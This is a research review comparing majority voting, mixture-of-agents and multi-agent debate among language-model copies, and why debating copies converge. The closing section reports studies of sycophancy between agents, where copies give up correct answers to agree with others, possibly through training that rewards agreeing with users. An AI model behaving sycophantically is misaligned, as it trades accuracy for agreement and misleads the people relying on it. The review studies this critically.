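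Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's experiment. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, since the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

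A developer can also keep the same panel and combine its votes differently. Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve. This isn't a general limit, since Balasubramanian and colleagues gained eight to ten points over a plain majority on other tasks by modelling which judges agree. Picking a better answer from the existing samples has a firmer limit, because at least one sample must be right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that when the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect selector couldn't have corrected the other errors.

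Giving copies different evidence seems the most promising way to reduce the mistakes they share, because they can then rely on more than the weights they have in common. If one copy searches a legal database and another runs a calculation, an error in the model's memory won't necessarily affect both. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend document search, tools, human feedback and separately trained models, but tested none of these.

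### Diversity and the cost of weaker members

A panel can gain independence and still lose accuracy if the new members are weak. Suppose a strong model is right with probability p, and two weaker models, each right with probability q, join it in a majority vote on yes-or-no questions. Even if all their errors are independent, the vote beats the strong model alone only if

( q / (1−q) )² > p / (1−p)

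If a strong model is right 90% of the time, adding two equally accurate weaker models and taking a majority vote improves on it only if each weaker model is right more than 75% of the time. This assumes the models' errors are independent. The majority is right 92.8% of the time if the weaker models are each 80% accurate, and 86.8% if they are each 70% accurate. If the weaker models tend to fail on the same questions as the strong one, the vote corrects fewer of its errors.

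In the best-known test of this trade-off, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had several different models answer a request, then had further models combine the answers into a better one instead of voting. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. They attributed the result to the combined strengths of different models.

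In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-MoA, which replaces the different models with six samples from the best one. On AlpacaEval, Self-MoA scored 65.7% and their mixed version 59.1%. The best model scored 53.1% alone and the other five between 25% and 44%, so the mix included much weaker answers. On each of three other tests, they tried more than 70 combinations of models and temperatures. Quality and diversity both improved results, but quality mattered more. On mathematics, raising the models' average accuracy by one standard deviation added 4.7 points, while raising diversity by one standard deviation added 2.8.

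Mixing models worked better when they were about equally good. On exam questions, a Llama and a Qwen model each scored about 66% alone. Six Llama samples combined scored 71.3%, six Qwen samples 69.0%, and three of each 70.7%. Someone who didn't know in advance which model's samples would combine better could have mixed them and scored only 0.6 percentage points below the better single-model panel.

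Self-MoA depends on knowing which model is best for the task. When Li and colleagues pooled questions on general knowledge, code and mathematics, the best mix of models scored 60.0%, slightly above the 59.7% for six samples from the best all-round model. Sending each question to the specialist in its subject, with the same model combining the answers, raised the score to 62.7%. A model read and merged the answers in all these tests, so the results may not apply exactly to voting.

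Li and colleagues also added a second model to a panel that already had 30 samples from Qwen. Adding Llama, which was about as accurate, raised the score by around two points. Adding a model that was five points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points. A developer choosing which model to add therefore needs to know how accurate each candidate is and which questions it gets wrong, and both require testing it on questions with known answers.

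## Whether debate improves answers more than voting does

The panels in the previous section voted without reading each other's answers. Debate adds an exchange, and researchers usually report its value as a gain in accuracy. The apparent gain depends on the baseline. Choi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on 300 GSM8K word problems. A single copy solved 75.7% of them, five copies voting without an exchange solved 94.3%, and five copies solved 94.0% after two exchanges. Debate therefore scored about 18 points higher than a single copy, but no higher than a vote.

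### What to compare a debate with

A debate uses more copies and more computation than a single run, and each copy answers more than once and reads the others' answers. Each baseline removes some of these differences.

| Baseline | What debate must add to beat it |
|---|---|
| One run | Anything at all, including the effect of the vote |
| A vote on the same copies' first answers | Some benefit from revising |
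| The reflection control, followed by a vote | Some benefit from reading the other answers |
| A simpler method at equal computing cost | Enough benefit to justify the expense |

Du and colleagues compared debate with a vote over six answers, the same number the debate produced, but no copy in the vote reviewed its own answer.

Even a single run's accuracy depends on the prompt, so whether debate beats it does too. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) complain in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* that developers of debate methods tend to test them on different benchmarks, often compare them only with a model told to answer directly, and seldom report how much computation they use. They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, the debate methods beat a direct answer in 34 of 45 cases.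 No method clearly beat a single run told to think step by step in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with the bare prompt, 74.7% with Du and colleagues' debate method, 80.7% in a single step-by-step run and 82.1% with a vote among step-by-step runs. The debates used their developers' own prompts, so some of the difference may be due to wording. Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that Du and colleagues' method did worse than the single run on all nine benchmarks. In their table, the debate method did better on both sets of mathematics problems and tied on a third benchmark. On MATH, it also beat the vote, by 75.4% to 74.0%.

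### How much of the gain comes from the vote

In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of each of two small models on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, medical knowledge and common sense. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | One run | Debate, two exchanges | Debate, five exchanges | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
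| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

After five exchanges, debate with Qwen was less accurate than a single run. After two exchanges, debate was more accurate than a single run but less accurate than voting, with both Qwen and Llama. With Qwen, voting's whole lead comes from 100 sums, of which voting got 99 right and debate 76. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting stays about 2.5 points ahead when the sums are left out. Du and colleagues had found that debate beat voting on very similar sums, so neither result on sums is strong evidence about arithmetic in general.

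Giving the copies roles changed little. When copies of Qwen had five different personas, debate scored about two points higher than voting on the medical questions, a difference of five questions out of 272, and 13 points lower on word problems.

### The martingale theorem

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. It represents a copy's belief as a weight for each possible answer, and the copy gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose every copy in the lamp example starts with a weight of 3 for the correct answer, 11, and a weight of 2 for the wrong answer, 10. Each copy then answers 11 with probability 60%. In an exchange, each copy sees all the panel's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it. With three copies, there are four possible results.

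| Copies that answered 11 | Probability | New weights on 11 and 10 | New belief in 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3 and 5 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4 and 4 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6 and 2 | 75.0% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%, which is where each copy started. The numbers in the example don't matter. If the weights add up to S and each of n copies gives the right answer with probability p, the right answer starts with a weight of pS and gains np on average. The expected belief after the exchange is therefore

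(pS + np) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. In the model, some debates strengthen the belief in the right answer and others weaken it, and on average the two effects balance.

The theorem is about each copy's belief, but a panel's answer depends on the vote, and for the vote the mathematical model is slightly less favourable to debate. In the lamp example, a vote on the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 64.2% of the time. Before the exchange, the copies' random errors are independent and partly cancel out. Afterwards, the same three answers have shifted every copy's belief, so the copies are more likely to be wrong together. On a question where the language model leans towards a wrong answer, the exchange slightly improves the vote's accuracy.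 In both cases, the exchange moves the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single copy.

This argument assumes that a right answer persuades no better than a wrong one. In the model, each answer a copy receives adds one to that answer's weight, whatever reasons come with it. Du and colleagues found that copies did better when they received each other's reasons as well as the answers, which counts against this assumption. The model also leaves out the possibility that a copy becomes more accurate by rereading its own working and spotting a mistake, without counting anybody's answers.

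To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues plotted the copies' average accuracy after each exchange and described the lines as "essentially flat". The theorem predicts flat lines, but they would also appear if good arguments helped on some questions and pressure from a wrong majority hurt on others. Qwen's results on sums are also hard to reconcile with a flat line. A single copy got 81% of the sums right, but after five exchanges the panel's vote was right on only 67%. When a vote of five is wrong, at most two copies can be right. Average accuracy could therefore have stayed near 80% only if all five copies were right whenever the vote was right, and two were right nearly every time it was wrong.

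The theorem suggests improving debate by making correct answers harder to dislodge than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried two rules that treat the majority answer as if it were correct. Under one, a copy that agrees with the majority keeps its answer. Under the other, each copy adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's average after two exchanges from 73.3% to about 76%, just short of the 76.9% from voting alone. In a third version, the program consulted the answer key and prevented copies from changing correct answers, and the average after five exchanges was 82.9%. No real system could do this, and the figure overstates the benefit of debate, because a copy that keeps guessing among four options will eventually pick the right one.

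### A second look without the other answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of revising an answer from the effect of reading other copies' answers. They ran ten copies of each of three small models for three rounds. In the debate, each copy received the other nine copies' answers, with shortened reasons. In the reflection control, it received only its own previous answer. In a further control, it received reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthens the context without helping with the question. All three conditions ended in a vote of ten, so the table compares debate with a stronger baseline than one copy reconsidering alone. GSM-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

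| Test | Model | One run | Debate | Unrelated text | Reflection control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
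| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate never beat the reflection control, in which the copies revised their answers after reading only their own work. On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's single-run accuracy. It must also have beaten a plain vote on the first-round answers, because at least one of the ten copies was right on only 39.7% of the problems, and no vote could have scored higher than that. But revising helped just as much in the reflection control. The first prompt had asked for no more than four lines of reasoning, so the later rounds may have given the copies room to finish the calculation.

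Qwen did better when a copy saw reasoning about an unrelated problem than when it saw the other copies' solutions to the problem it was solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated text was still sound arithmetic, so a copy might pick up useful steps from it.

These are small models, and five of the six rows use only 100 questions, each answered in three runs. The significance tests appear to treat the runs as 300 separate questions, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Even by these tests, Llama's differences could be due to chance. Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard depended on the sampling temperature. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, the reflection control fell to 60.0% and debate scored 61.7%. The result for Qwen on GSM-Hard is more reliable because it covers 1,017 problems and the methods ranked similarly at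 both temperatures.

Debate also used a reported 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as the reflection control, and almost all of the extra tokens were read rather than written. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, the copies wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem in either condition, but read 15,800 in the debate and 3,100 in the control. Ten copies that each read nine answers process 90 texts per exchange, while three copies process six, so debate would add less reading in a panel of the usual size. Letting each of the ten copies read only two others cut total tokens by more than half and left accuracy about the same.

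Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a single run with ten times the usual output limit. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen scored 66.7% this way using about 600 tokens, while a debate scored 60.7% using 17,400. On GSM-Hard, the single run scored 43.5%, about 15 points below the debate, though it gave the most accuracy per token on both tests.

### Collapse and correction

A debate can change many answers without changing the overall score. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, count two kinds of change separately. A collapse is when debate turns a correct initial majority into a wrong one, and a correction is when it turns a wrong initial majority into a correct one. Their worked example is a panel of three copies of GLM-4.6, an open Chinese model, answering 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

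| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 preserved | 6 collapsed | 152 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 corrected | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, which looks as though debate did almost nothing, but 11 of the panel's verdicts had changed between right and wrong. If a is the initial accuracy, k the share of wrong majorities that debate corrects and c the share of right ones that collapse, then

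change in accuracy = (1 − a)k − ac

Here debate corrected 5 of 48 wrong majorities (k = 10.4%) and overturned 6 of 152 right ones (c = 3.9%). Accuracy fell even though k was more than twice c, because right majorities outnumbered wrong ones three to one. At an initial accuracy of 76%, k must be 3.2 times c for debate to break even, and at 95% it must be 19 times c. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, had a lower ratio of k to c, correcting 16.3% of wrong majorities and losing 10.2% of right ones. But its initial accuracy was only 50.6%, so debate raised it by almost three points. The same tendency to revise answers can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

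The main experiment comprised 6,925 debates among three copies, with three exchanges each.

| Model | Debates | Collapses | Corrections | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | +0.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | +19.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | +34.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 200 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 200 | 1 | 10 | +4.5 |

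To avoid the 253 collapses, a developer could keep the initial majority every time. Li and colleagues calculated that, for the four open models, this would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Keeping the initial majority is the same as voting without debate, so debate was 8.5 points more accurate than voting in these runs. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that voting accounts for essentially all of the improvement.

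But most of that gain came from one model. Qwen3-4B supplied 461 of the 804 corrections, and without it the advantage falls to about three points. The jump for Qwen3-8B is also suspiciously large. Its initial majorities were right only 28% of the time, compared with about 60% for its single answers to similar questions in another part of the study. Its starting score may have been low for reasons unrelated to persuasion, perhaps because the program could not read some of the first answers.

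Li and colleagues also looked for a rule that would stop only the harmful debates. They trained a program to predict collapses from how easily each model changed its answers under questioning, and tuned the rule for overall accuracy. The tuned rule never stopped a debate, because on the models used for tuning, every setting that stopped any debates lost at least as much accuracy as it gained.

### Debate against private revision

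If debate beats a vote on the initial answers, that shows revising helped, but not that reading other copies' answers did. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues therefore ran a reflection control called private revision. It started from the same saved first answers as debate and used the debate prompt, but each copy's prompt included only its own previous response.

Eleven of these comparisons used models in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Debate produced more correct answers than voting in all eleven, and in seven the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The gain ranged from 1 to 50 questions out of 1,324 on the hardest MATH problems, and from 6 to 44 out of 1,000 on MMLU-Pro. Collapses still occurred in reasoning mode. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer, its collapses on MMLU-Pro fell from 43 to 33 and its corrections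 from 78 to 49, because it made fewer mistakes to begin with.

Twelve further comparisons used mostly small models without reasoning mode. Debate led in all of them, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. When copies of two of the models were given a more neutral prompt to review their own work, private revision trailed debate by about 2.5 points.

These results contradict Bertalanič and Fortuna's, but much of debate's lead depends on how the program scores a tie. Three copies can give three different answers, and private copies do so more often because they can't see each other's answers and converge. Li and colleagues counted every tie as wrong. A developer who needs an answer would pick one at random, and would be right a third of the time if one of the three was correct. With ties scored that way, debate ranged from 1.6 points ahead of voting to 0.4 points behind in the twelve comparisons. Its lead remained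 statistically clear in seven, so reading the other answers seems to have helped a little.

Li and colleagues don't report the same adjustment for the reasoning models, but it might shrink those models' lead. Debate raised the number of MATH problems that gpt-oss-20b's panels got right from 1,155 to 1,226. Corrections minus collapses account for only 13 of those 71 extra answers, and the other 58 came from panels that had started with a tie.

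### Groups of different models

Debate can also lower accuracy in panels of different models, even though these might have more new information to exchange than copies do. Wynn and colleagues compared the accuracy of votes taken before and after debate in ten groups of three, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions in all ten groups, on MMLU in seven, and on GSM8K in four.

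Mixing models did not reliably help. Two copies of Llama with one of Mistral lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each test, a larger loss than for three copies of Llama, even though Llama was the stronger model and had the majority. One GPT-4o-mini with two copies of Llama gained 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K. The group with one of each model gained 5.6 and 3.4 points, but its MMLU score after the gain was 63.4%, far below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. Each result comes from 100 questions drawn five times, with standard errors of about two points, so the smaller changes may be chance.

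Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful. They changed existing debate methods so that a randomly chosen model wrote each response, and report that every method improved. Both findings can be true, because a debate among different models may give better answers than a debate among copies but worse answers than a vote or the best model alone.

### Why the studies disagree

The clearest conflict is between the two experiments with a reflection control, and their designs differ in several ways that could matter.

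| | Bertalanič and Fortuna | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 10 | 3 |
| First answer | At most four lines of reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning |
| What a copy reads in debate | Shortened reasons from nine others | The panel's responses |
| Treatment of ties | The answer with more stated confidence wins | A tie counts as wrong |
| Debate compared with reflection | 1.7 to 27.6 points lower | 1.4 to 4.8 points higher, or from 0.4 lower to 1.6 higher with credit for ties |

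A copy is more likely to find the step where another went wrong if it can read the full reasoning, so shortening the reasoning may have removed much of debate's benefit. Ten copies also tie less often than three, which takes away one of debate's advantages. Nobody has varied these features one at a time across the two designs, so we can't tell which matters most.

Unreadable answers can distort the comparison in either direction. Programs usually search a response for a final answer in a set format, and a model that reaches its length limit never writes one. Ministral's debates on MMLU-Hard first scored 26 points below the reflection control, largely because reading nine other answers made the copies write so much that 82% of their final responses hit the limit. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit, the gap shrank to three points. Unreadable answers don't explain Ministral's even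 larger deficit on GSM-Hard, where almost all its answers were readable. In 56 of the 100 GSM-Hard cases where reflection succeeded and debate failed, most of the copies had started with the right answer.

Missing first answers have the opposite effect, because a panel that first gives a readable answer in a later round appears to have corrected a mistake. When Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 198 science questions from GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 74.7%, but 40 panels had no readable majority at the start, compared with 15 that had no final answer at the end. In another set of runs, debate seemed to do harm, with 129 collapses and 97 corrections, but several Qwen models had spent their whole allowance on reasoning and never stated an answer. After Li and colleagues reran those models with reasoning mode off, there were 22 collapses and 23 corrections.

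Differences between models explain some of the remaining conflict. Llama-3.1-8B appears in all these studies, and its results are fairly consistent. With this model, debate scored about three points lower on average than a vote on first answers in Choi and colleagues' experiment, 3.4 to 4.4 points lower on Wynn and colleagues' three tests, and 0.6 points higher in Li and colleagues' runs. The type of question predicts debate's effect less well. Debate helped Qwen2.5-7B with common sense and hurt it on word problems, but Wynn and colleagues' groups mostly showed the reverse.

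### Illusory, fragile or conditional

Many of the gains over a single run don't show that discussion helps. On Choi and colleagues' word problems, the gains came from voting, and on GSM-Hard they came from taking a second look. But discussion does appear to help in some cases. Li and colleagues' comparisons started from the same first answers, and in most of them, reading the other copies' answers kept a small advantage even with credit for ties.

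Anyone who calls debate's gains conditional should be able to name the conditions beforehand. The formula for collapse and correction partly does this, since it implies that debate has more to gain where initial majorities are often wrong. But Bertalanič and Fortuna chose hard questions for that reason and found no benefit over reflection. Li and colleagues tried to predict which debates to stop, but this didn't improve on letting them all run.

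On present evidence, debate has a fragile advantage over a vote in which each copy first reconsiders its own answer. The advantage is at most a few points, and it can become a disadvantage when the length limit, the rule for ties, the temperature or the model changes. None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026, and the reasoning models in Li and colleagues' follow-up had at most 32 billion weights. Larger models may follow each other's arguments better, but they also start with fewer mistakes to correct. A developer considering debate would need to test it on their own questions against both a vote and a reflection control, counting ties and unreadable answers the same way for all three.

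## Why copies come to agree during debate

Debate reliably makes copies agree, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran panels of three copies for twelve rounds on questions they initially disagreed on. By the last round, 94% to 99% of the debating panels were unanimous, compared with about 36% of panels whose copies reconsidered alone. How strongly this agreement supports an answer depends on what caused it.

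### Four causes of convergence

Suppose copy A in the lamp example first answers 10, reads copy B's answer and changes to 11. At least four things could explain the change:

- **Instability.** A would have changed its answer anyway when asked a second time.
- **Learning from a good argument.** B's point about the gaps between lamps showed A its mistake.
- **Conformity to a stated answer.** A switched because another copy had answered 11, whatever the reasons.
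- **Sycophancy from training.** Fine-tuning gave the model a general tendency to agree with views put to it, right or wrong.

A single transcript can't show which explanation is correct, but each one predicts a different result when something about the debate changes.

| Cause | Comparison to run | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instability | Ask A to reconsider without showing it B's answer | A changes to 11 about as often |
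| Learning from a good argument | Replace B's reasons with fluent but faulty ones | A changes less often |
| Conformity to a stated answer | Show A the number 11 without any reasons | A still changes, and more often if more copies give 11 |
| Sycophancy from training | Run the same debate with the model as it was before fine-tuning | A changes less often |

The causes can overlap. For example, sycophancy may cause conformity. "Conformity" here means only the measured pattern in which a copy adopts another's answer although it would have kept its own if it had reconsidered alone. Conformity is not always a mistake, because a majority vote is often more accurate than a single run, and a copy that switches to the most common answer is in effect adopting the result of that vote.

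### How many answers would have changed anyway

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of those questions, the researchers went back to each copy's first answer and asked the copy again in three separate ways: showing it no other answers, showing it the other copies' answers without their reasons, and showing it both answers and reasons. This produced 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question.

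| What the copy did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept it alone, but adopted another copy's bare answer | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Kept it in both those conditions, but adopted another's answer after reading reasons | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Kept it in all three conditions | 1,687 | | | |
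| Anything else | 143 | | | |

Instability was the most common pattern, with copies changing 37% of their answers when they saw no others. Of the 3,277 answers that did not change in this private condition, 29.3% changed when the copy saw the others' bare answers. Without the private condition, instability would have looked like influence, because 55% of the changes that followed a bare answer came from copies that also changed their answers when alone.

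The rate of instability varies between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same kind of question. It also depends on the instruction. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A debate prompt that invites revision will therefore produce some changes regardless of what the other copies wrote.

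The 29.3% figure probably overstates conformity. Hao and colleagues ran the private condition once per case, and a copy that kept its answer that time might have changed it on a second private attempt. On questions where a model's answers vary among two or three options, the new answer will often match one that another copy gave. A second private run would have shown how many of the 960 switches to expect by chance.

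Copies can also shift in the same direction without persuading each other. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how confident eight small models were in a claim before and after they read another agent's stated confidence. In 22% to 68% of exchanges, depending on the model, the new confidence did not fall between the model's earlier figure and the other agent's, as it would have if the model had averaged the two. Sometimes it moved away from the other agent's figure. The two smallest models became more confident on average, by almost the same amount for true claims as for false ones.

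Small drifts like these add up. Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the populations came to believe false claims. Changing which agents could read each other had almost no effect. In smaller tests with twelve real copies, panels of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B ended with an average confidence in false claims of 73% and 79%, respectively. The copies would have appeared to persuade each other, but much of the change in their confidence came from a shared habit.

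### Good arguments and bad ones

In the GPT-4o experiment, copies that saw the others' answers were more likely to switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong, provided that one of those answers was correct. Among copies that had kept their answers when alone, 1,466 had started with the right answer, and 20% of them switched to a wrong one after seeing only the others' answers. Another 920 had started wrong but could see a correct answer, and 38% of them adopted it. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many other copies supported each first answer, these rates became 24% and 33%. Almost half of the copies that had started wrong had no correct answer to adopt.

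A copy was much more likely to end with an answer when more of the other copies gave it. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to control how many of the other four copies were right. The copy under test ended with the right answer 5.6% of the time when none of the others was right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. Conformity can produce this pattern, but it can also arise if the copy reasonably treats the others' answers as evidence of which answer the model reaches most often.

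Reading the reasoning did less to help copies tell right answers from wrong ones. In the 487 cases where only the full reasoning changed a copy's answer, the changes introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. Hao and colleagues also directly tested how persuasive a bad argument is. They took questions on which GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead, picked a wrong answer for each, and varied the text that came with it. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

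| Text supporting the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does nothing to solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are high partly because of how the questions were chosen, and the texts also differ in length. Even so, a specific argument persuaded all three models more than general text did, so they were responding to content, though not only to good content. GPT-4o adopted more wrong answers when the supporting text contained no argument, while DeepSeek adopted fewer. So when a copy adopts an answer after reading reasons for it, that is weak evidence that it learned something. The evidence would be stronger if copies were shown sound and faulty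 arguments for equally popular answers and the sound ones persuaded them more often.

Reading reasons did help individual copies. On the disputed questions, they were right 45.9% of the time after reading answers and reasons, compared with 42.2% after reconsidering alone. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, because the full exchange turned 107 wrong majorities into right ones and 107 right majorities into wrong ones, compared with private reconsideration. A copy that joins an already correct majority raises average accuracy without changing the vote.

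These results come from an old model, one exchange and multiple-choice questions. In eight combinations of models and tests, copies that switched to another copy's answer corrected at least as many errors as they introduced, but the difference was statistically clear only for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

If a copy learns from an argument, one might expect its written reasoning to show what it learned. Batra and colleagues tested whether this reasoning comes before the change of answer. They took responses in which a copy had changed its answer, removed all of the copy's written reasoning, and made the model choose an option immediately. If this choice matched the answer the copy had originally gone on to write, the change had begun before the copy wrote any reasoning.

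| Model | Already matched, after reading other copies | Already matched, in the reflection control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript may therefore justify an answer the model already favoured. But the comparison between debate and reflection is somewhat uneven, because a copy in a debate has often just read the new answer, whereas a copy reconsidering alone usually has to come up with it. The early choice is also not fixed. When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning about an unrelated question before Qwen's forced choice, the gap between debate and reflection fell from 43 points to under 5. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap almost unchanged.

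A copy that chooses early may still have taken the argument into account while reading. To find which part of a message influenced the copy, Batra and colleagues measured the odds that it would choose another copy's answer over its own. On Qwen, the answer alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, and the reasoning without its final line multiplied them by about 3.7. Reasoning also accounted for most of the influence on Gemma. However, an argument usually reveals its conclusion even without the last line, so the test can't fully separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the answer.

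### Labels that show whose answer is whose

A text's influence also depends on whether it is labeled as the copy's own previous answer or as another agent's. Batra and colleagues swapped the two texts while leaving the labels in place. Labeling a text as the copy's own answer multiplied the odds that the copy would choose that text's answer by 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Changing where that labeled text appeared in the prompt had almost no effect.

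The description of the other agent also mattered. Saying that it had a strong rather than a poor track record multiplied the odds by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Calling it a professor rather than a member of the public had a much smaller effect on every model, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. A developer who assigns roles to copies may therefore change which one the others follow without adding any knowledge.

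Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied labels by removing them. Each copy read its own previous response and one other, either with the usual labels or as two unlabelled opinions in random order. They then looked at cases where the two responses disagreed and calculated

conformity = P( new answer = the other's answer | the two disagreed )

obstinacy = P( new answer = own previous answer | the two disagreed )

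With labels, copies of Qwen2.5-32B adopted the other answer on 80% of disputed medical questions and kept their own on 19%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, they adopted the other answer on 51% and kept their own on 49%, a gap of 2.4 points. Removing the labels shifted copies towards their own answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test.

Their explanation extends their model from *Debate or Vote*, where each answer a copy reads adds 1 to that answer's weight. The new version lets a copy's own answer add a different amount from the other copy's. Suppose A and B both start with a weight of 3 for "11 lamps" and 2 for "10 lamps", and A has answered 10 while B has answered 11. If each copy's own answer adds 1 and the other's adds 3, A adopts B's answer with probability 6/9 and B adopts A's with probability 5/9, an average of 61%. If both answers add 1, the probabilities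 are 4/7 and 3/7, an average of 50%.

Once the labels are gone, a copy can no longer tell which text is its own, so the gap should be near zero. A gap near zero therefore doesn't show that the copy has started to judge arguments on their merits. The effect on right and wrong answers is more informative. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, hiding the labels made copies 64% less likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but only 15% less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one.

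The two studies seem to conflict. Batra and colleagues found that text gets more weight when it is labelled as the copy's own, while Choi and colleagues found that labels give more weight to the other agent's response. Both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The studies also measured at different points, one before the model wrote any reasoning and the other at its final answer. In addition, the labelled prompt that Choi and colleagues used ends with an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions", right after the other agent's response. The copy could treat this as an instruction to give that response special attention, whereas in the unlabelled prompt the same words cover both responses. Some of the apparent deference to the other agent may therefore come from following this instruction.

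### Sycophancy between copies

Fine-tuning could make copies agree because people often prefer replies that agree with them, and training on those preferences rewards agreement. In Du and colleagues' program, the other copies' answers are labeled as user messages, so a habit of agreeing with users might carry over to debate.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. They ran debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B and had GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and score each debater's sycophancy from 0 to 100. On common-sense questions, the scores correlated at 0.90 with how often a debater gave up a correct answer during a disagreement.

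This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The grader is told to judge whether a debater changed its response to match the others without independent reasoning, so giving up a correct answer to match another agent's wrong one is likely to raise both measures. The grader also has to infer independence from written reasoning, which the early-choice test suggests may come after the debater has chosen its answer. Neither measure shows that a debater was seeking harmony.

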